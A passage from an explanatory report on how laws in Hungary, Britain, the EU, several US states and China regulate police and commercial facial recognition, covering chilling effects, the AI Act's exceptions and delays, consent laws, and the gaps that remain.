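- In 2024, they could also search it for petty offences punishable by detention.
- In 2025, they could search it for every petty offence, including those punishable only by a fine.

One clause of the 2025 act deleted the words "also punishable by detention" from a heading in the 2015 act. The state did not have to photograph anyone again or build a new database. Asking in 2015 for the power to identify people at a peaceful march would probably have met more resistance than adding that power later to a system already in use.

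Hungarian police may keep the power to use face recognition after the ban it was meant to enforce has ended. Hungary elected a new government in April 2026, and that year's Pride took place without restrictions. In June, Hegyi (2026), a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, noted in *A tiltakozás alapjog!* that police could still use face recognition against peaceful protesters, and proposed limiting it at assemblies to people who commit violence. Parliament removed the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the child protection law in October. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports that campaigners want parliament to review other discriminatory laws. The rule on face searches is in separate acts and applies to petty offences of every kind.

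Britain's Home Office has proposed letting police search driving licence and passport photographs by face. Some forces have already begun such searches without waiting for a new law. The campaign groups Big Brother Watch and Privacy International found that police searches of the passport database rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023. Webster does not oppose police access to such records but wants it strictly controlled, because other bodies collected the records for other purposes.

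There is a reasonable case for the change, because custody photographs show only people whom the police have arrested. A search of them cannot identify an offender with no record, and the risk of a false match falls mainly on the groups that the police arrest most. A gallery of all drivers would spread that risk more evenly. But about 50 million people hold a British licence, so this gallery would be larger than the police database and would produce more false matches, many of them with people who have never had contact with the police. Robert Williams, the man wrongly arrested in Detroit, was in the gallery searched there only because he had once applied for a driving licence.

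### Does surveillance keep people at home?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences of being seen doing it. Gina Romero, the UN expert on freedom of assembly, studied this with Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, the academics who had examined the Met's early trials. They collected testimony from 152 activists. Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* reports that the researchers found the effects profound and called them a systemic threat to democracy.

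Unlike a count of marchers, testimony of this kind can explain how fear changes what people do. It cannot show how common the fear is, because the researchers did not draw a random sample of the public. They may also have missed the worst cases, since people who have left politics altogether are hard to find. The study also covers digital surveillance in general. *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026) describes activists whose phones had been bugged, and a person who fears both a bugged phone and a camera may not know which one kept them at home.

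Surveys cover a wider public, but they record what people say they will do, and people often act differently. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the city's mayor, reported that 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition.

Jonathon Penney measured actual behaviour in a 2016 study of Wikipedia. Views of terrorism-related articles fell abruptly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. This is stronger evidence that surveillance can deter lawful activity, but reading an article alone is very different from joining a crowd.

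The turnout at Budapest Pride in 2025 shows that the threat of face recognition does not always keep crowds away, though some people may still have been too afraid to march. ECNL estimates that 200,000 to 300,000 people took part, and *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026) gives the organisers' figure of 350,000 to 400,000. Suppose 30,000 people would normally have marched, fear kept 10,000 of them at home, and anger at the ban brought 200,000 newcomers. Attendance would have been about seven times the usual number even though a third of the regulars stayed away, perhaps including teachers and civil servants with the most to lose.

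To measure the effect of the cameras alone, researchers would need police to announce facial recognition at a random selection of many similar events. They would also have to ask who came, not only how many. Police forces are unlikely to agree to that experiment at political protests, so the size of the effect will probably remain uncertain.

### Phones, deletion and legal limits

Defenders of the technology reply that governments can already track people without it. Phones constantly reveal their location to the network, and according to Liberty, British police have an app that searches number plate records for suspicious journeys. In the Iranian case, too, much of the tracking relied on number plates. Banning facial recognition would therefore not end tracking. But a protester can leave a phone at home and go on foot, and a number plate identifies a car rather than its passengers. Facial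 recognition can identify people in both situations, and it can link a phone with no registered owner to the person carrying it.

A stronger reply is that a system need not keep records of everyone it scans. The Met deletes the templates of people who do not match its watchlist, and without stored templates nobody can look up where a passer-by was last Tuesday. This does not protect people on the watchlist, however, and a government could put known protesters on one while deleting everybody else's data. Deleting templates also achieves little if the operator keeps the video, because software can make new templates from it later. Moscow's metro has to store its data for at least 30 days, and Hungarian police may keep footage of a demonstration for as long as proceedings last.

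Both replies depend on the operator following rules. Such rules have sometimes held, as when Ed Bridges won his case against South Wales Police. In Hungary they lasted until a government with a two-thirds majority wanted to ban a march, and parliament changed them without public consultation. Voters then replaced that government, and its successor used the same majority to start undoing the changes. Keeping the databases separate is harder to reverse than a rule. Police can start searching an existing national face register the day after a vote, but if there is no register, the government has to build one, which gives opponents time to object.

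## Which laws limit it, and do they address the harms?

Few countries have one law that covers every use of face recognition, and most existing rules target a single harm. Corroboration rules are meant to stop a mistaken search from leading to an arrest, and testing requirements are meant to reduce bias. Consent laws address secret collection, while bans on live cameras address pervasive tracking. A rule aimed at one harm rarely helps with another. For example, Detroit's limits on line-ups do not stop a company from copying photographs from the web, and a consent law for companies would not have prevented the arrest of Robert Williams.

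### The EU's ban on live identification by police

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited police from using "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, with three exceptions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

- The system identifies people against a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement.
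- It does so without significant delay. Police cannot escape the ban by building in a short pause.
- The place is open to the public, even if it is privately owned.
- The police are using the system, or somebody is using it on their behalf.

Unlocking a phone is verification, so it falls outside the ban. A supermarket that scans customers for its own purposes also falls outside it, although data protection law still applies. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of the banned use: police cameras that look for wanted people in a shopping mall. The Met's operations in Croydon would therefore probably be illegal in the EU unless each one fitted an exception.

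Article 5 of the AI Act allows live identification only when it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect or convict in a case that involves a listed crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, with a maximum sentence of at least four years

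Even then, police have to go through several steps:

1. The country passes a law that permits the use and names the purposes and crimes. In a country without such a law, police may not use the exceptions at all.
2. The force assesses the effect on people's rights and registers the system in an EU database. In an emergency it may register late.
3. A judge or an independent authority approves the particular use and limits its time, place and targets. In an emergency, police can start first but must apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they have to stop and delete everything.
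4. Two trained people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.
5. The force notifies two regulators, which report to the European Commission every year.

In London, by contrast, a senior officer approves the deployment. The EU rules also allow police to use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", which is hard to reconcile with a long general watchlist. But police looking for one kidnapper still have to scan everyone who walks past the camera, so the law makes mass scanning rarer without changing what it involves.

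The European Parliament voted for a complete ban in June 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. National governments wanted exceptions, and an investigation described in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems* named France as the leader of that effort.

### Searches after the event, and what the 2026 amendment postponed

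The AI Act classes retrospective searches by police as high-risk rather than banning them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires police searching for a suspect to get approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours. Every search must be linked to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a search result.

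The approval rule has a large exemption. Police do not need approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The Detroit search that produced Williams's name would probably have qualified for the exemption, because the shop's cameras had recorded the theft. Williams would have had to rely on the rule against decisions based solely on a search result, and a detective could argue that a line-up had provided other evidence.

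None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* attributes the delay to the need to have technical standards ready. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by that date must comply only if they are substantially modified, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that keeps its present software may therefore have until August 2030. The amendment also postponed the requirement for two people to confirm a match, which belongs to the same group of rules, but left the ban on live identification in place.

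The difference between live and retrospective searches matters in Hungary, where the law lets police identify people who attend a banned march. A Commission spokesperson said the law's legality under the AI Act would depend on which kind of search police used, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. ECNL argues that the law breaks the Act's ban on live identification because it allows the practice for minor offences. If police photograph a march and search the pictures the following week, the ban doesn't apply and the high-risk duties have not started, though marchers have as much reason to fear that search as a live one. For now, the main EU limit on such a search is an older directive, which lets police use biometric data only when strictly necessary.

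The public may also learn little about these systems. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the EU exempts high-risk systems used for policing, migration and border control from many of its transparency requirements.

### The EU's ban on scraping

Article 5 also bans selling or using AI systems that create or expand face databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV. Clearview AI and PimEyes built their collections this way. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

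Earlier fines achieved little, so a larger one will not by itself change how a company like Clearview behaves. The Article 5 ban could work better against customers in Europe, because it covers use as well as sale. However, it applies to systems that "create or expand" a database, and a customer could argue that searching an existing one does neither. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 a year after its bans took effect.

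### What the British government has proposed

England and Wales have no statute written specifically for facial recognition. Police use it under general powers, within limits set by human rights, equality and data protection law. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agrees with the government that this gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence. The High Court found the Metropolitan Police's policy lawful in the case brought by Thompson and Carlo, but the ruling did not create a national standard.

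On 4 November 2026, the government published its plans in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). They have four main parts:

- a statute that gives police and other public bodies specific powers and duties
- a single oversight body that takes over the work of the existing ones and checks compliance
- independent testing of software for bias by age, sex and race
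- a statutory code of practice for police and a separate legal code for businesses that use the technology against crime

The Home Office says that if a police force breaks the rules, the new body could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop the force from using the technology. The announcement does not mention a judge's approval before a deployment.

The planned limit on live facial recognition looks weak. Police could use it only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". At the Met's rate of about one arrest for every 3,500 faces, scanning 10,000 shoppers would lead to about three arrests, with only a 6% chance of none. Nearly any busy street might therefore pass the test. The law would also require use to be proportionate, so most of the protection depends on how it defines "proportionate".

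Mandatory bias tests would help only if the law also fixed the match threshold or required a new test whenever police changed it. Otherwise a force could pass the test at a high threshold and then lower it, as police lowered theirs in 2024.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans, under which the new body would absorb his office. But his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists what they leave out. He asks which safeguards Parliament will write into the act and which will appear only in the code. He also asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether each technology works and is acceptable, how national standards will emerge, whether the new body will have enough money and expertise, and how the code for businesses will be enforced.

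The last of these questions matters to people like Warren Rajah and Byron Long, whom shops wrongly treated as offenders. A code would help them only if it made shops check new watchlist entries and gave customers a quick way to challenge a mistake. In *Two Cameras, Two Rules*, Page argues for consistent standards for police and private use of live facial recognition in public spaces. The government has chosen separate codes but promises to make the two approaches consistent.

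The government announced in May 2026 that its Police Reform Bill would contain the rules. Webster was still waiting for the bill on 17 November, and by early December there were no reports that it had been introduced. The Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November (*New inquiry*, 2026), so MPs may take evidence before they see the bill's text. Police in England and Wales began using the cameras years before the government proposed a law for them, whereas Scottish ministers intend to make sure that police use is lawful before deployments begin, according to Computer Weekly.

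### Illinois and Texas: consent and the right to sue

The United States has no federal statute on face recognition, so people's protection depends largely on where they live. The strictest law on companies is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before scanning someone's face, a company has to explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get the person's written consent. It may not sell the data, and must publish a schedule for deleting it.

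Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is effective because it lets people sue. Anyone whose data a company collects unlawfully can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that claimants need not show any further injury. Facebook settled a case about its photo-tagging feature for $650 million, and another suit under the law led to a settlement that restricted Clearview's sales to private companies.

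In 2023, the same court held that every scan could count as a new violation. At $1,000 a scan, a worker whose employer scanned them twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years could in principle claim $2.5 million. Legislators amended the law the following year so that repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation, which cuts that claim to $1,000. The change removed some absurd sums, but it also made breaking the law much cheaper for a small employer.

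Consent gives weak protection to people who can't realistically refuse, and the Illinois law lets an employer make signing the consent form a condition of the job. The law also exempts state and local government and their contractors, so it hardly affects the police. A bill introduced in 2026 would ban police use of facial recognition altogether, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois bill would bar police use of facial recognition, biometric surveillance*.

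Texas passed a similar consent law in 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the same tagging feature in 2022, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement was more than twice the size of the Illinois one, but the money went to the state rather than to users. The suit came 13 years after the law passed and seven years after private lawyers sued in Illinois, and by then Facebook had already switched the feature off.

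### American limits on the police

By the end of 2024, about fifteen states had laws limiting police use of facial recognition. Several forbid police from arresting someone on the basis of a search result alone. Maryland's 2024 law also restricts searches to serious crimes. It requires prosecutors to tell defendants about the searches, which addresses a harm to the many people who never learn why police suspected them. Montana generally requires a warrant.

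Police can technically comply with a rule that a facial recognition result cannot be the only evidence by adding a line-up, as they did in the Williams case. Detroit's settlement prevents this, but only in that city. The Kentucky ruling also puts pressure on detectives, though it comes from a single trial court.

Virginia law allows police to use only software that found the right person at least 98% of the time in a relevant NIST test and performed with minimal variation between demographic groups. The 98% figure does not count false positives, so a system that returns a long candidate list for every search can reach it easily. The state also bars police from tracking an identified person through public places in real time, a harm that accuracy requirements would not prevent.

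In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using face recognition, and more than a dozen others followed. Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses that serve the public. These bans have proved easy to get round, and some places have repealed theirs. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020 but replaced it with limited permission in July 2022, during a rise in violent crime. Its officers later bypassed those limits through Project NOLA. Virginia effectively banned local police from using face recognition in 2021 by requiring them to get specific permission from the state legislature, but it too loosened its rule in 2022.

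State and city laws also do little about federal agents. An immigration officer in Portland can still scan a stranger's face with Mobile Fortify.

### China's duty to offer an alternative

China's rules on face recognition came into force on 1 June 2025. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued them after years of complaints about compulsory face checks. In the best-known case, the law lecturer Guo Bing sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had told season-ticket holders to register their faces, and in 2021 a court ordered the park to delete his data.

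Under the new rules, an organisation must have a specific purpose and a real need for facial recognition, and must choose the method that affects people least. If it relies on consent, it has to ask for consent to the face check separately from its general terms. It generally has to keep face data on the device that collected it. An organisation that stores the face data of 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities.

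The most distinctive rule protects people who refuse face recognition. If another method can do the same job, face recognition cannot be the only way to prove identity, and anyone who declines it must have a reasonable and convenient alternative. A housing estate that lets residents in by face would also have to accept a card. This goes further than Illinois law, which lets an employer tell a worker to consent or leave. The rule would also help people whom a system repeatedly fails to recognise, if staff know about the alternative and offer it.

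The rules restrict the state much less. Cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs, and nobody may install them in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. But Chinese police already cite "public security" to justify their cameras, and the rules do not require a court's approval. The rules can protect a customer from an intrusive landlord or shop, but they offer little protection to a Uyghur at a police checkpoint. They also exempt developing face recognition software and training its algorithms.

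### Ban it, authorise it or test it?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants governments to ban police use outright. A ban is simple to understand and doesn't depend on police following a complicated policy or a regulator noticing when they don't. The main argument against it is that some dangerous people would remain free. The Croydon cameras led police to suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, and a complete ban would prevent arrests made this way as well as stops of innocent shoppers. Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, argued against a complete EU ban in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*. A ban may also last only until crime becomes the main political issue, as happened in New Orleans.

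Liberty prefers case-by-case approval, which the EU also chose for its exceptions. Gikay (2026) proposes a version for Britain with graduated levels of authorisation and some crimes excluded. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the rules to cover every public body that enforces the law, including the tax and benefits authorities. But whoever gives approval usually hears only from the police, as the judges who signed the warrants for Williams and Angela Lipps did.

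British police forces run 25,000 searches on the national database each month. At 15 minutes for each request, reviewing them all would take 6,250 hours a month, the work of about 42 full-time officials. A government could afford that, but people who review four requests an hour all day may stop reading them carefully.

Technical standards appeal to governments and suppliers because they allow wider use of facial recognition. Virginia's 98% rule and part of the Home Office's plan take this approach. Standards are the best remedy for bad software, which judges and detectives cannot recognise from a result. They cannot settle whether police should scan crowds at all, and a more accurate system is also better at tracking people.

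The EU's rules combine all of these approaches. The main disagreement is over whether finding one wanted person can justify scanning thousands of others. The judges in the Bridges case gave no extra weight to the number of people scanned, whereas campaigners think the effect on a protest or a public square depends on everyone there. Lower error rates cannot resolve that disagreement, but evidence of how many people stay away from places where scanning is used might.

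### What does the British public think?

The Home Office asked a nationally representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales how aware they were of the technology, how acceptable they found different uses and what worried them. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The survey is much better evidence of public opinion than the consultation, which drew 1,261 online responses and 588 emails from people who chose to take part. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) notes that the Home Office did not treat those responses as representative. Yet in its November announcement, the Home Office relied on the consultation when it said there was "strong support", and gave no percentages from the survey.

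General support also doesn't show which limits people would accept. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, says the public backs the technology "by and large", but TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* quotes her as saying she would not expect police to use it to find someone with an unpaid parking fine. In a 2019 survey of about 4,100 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, 55% wanted the government to restrict police use and 46% wanted the right to opt out. People can't opt out of live cameras, because the cameras have to scan their faces to tell whether to ignore them.

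### Where the gaps are

| Harm | Rules aimed at it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrest after a search | Corroboration laws in some US states; EU ban on decisions based solely on a result | A line-up may count as other evidence; the EU rule starts in December 2027 at the earliest |
| More errors for some groups | Virginia's NIST requirement; planned UK bias tests | Police may change the threshold after the test |
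| Secret collection by companies | Illinois and Texas consent laws; EU ban on scraping | Companies abroad can ignore fines; the Illinois law exempts government |
| Live scanning of crowds by police | EU ban with exceptions; US city bans | The UK plan may allow it on most busy streets; city bans do not bind federal agents |
| Identifying protesters from pictures afterwards | EU limits on retrospective searches | Police may be able to use existing systems without these limits until 2030 |
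| False accusations in shops | Data protection law; planned UK code for businesses | The UK has not said how it will enforce the code |
| Losing access to a service after refusing or failing a face check | China's duty to offer an alternative | Staff may not offer it; Illinois lets employers require consent |
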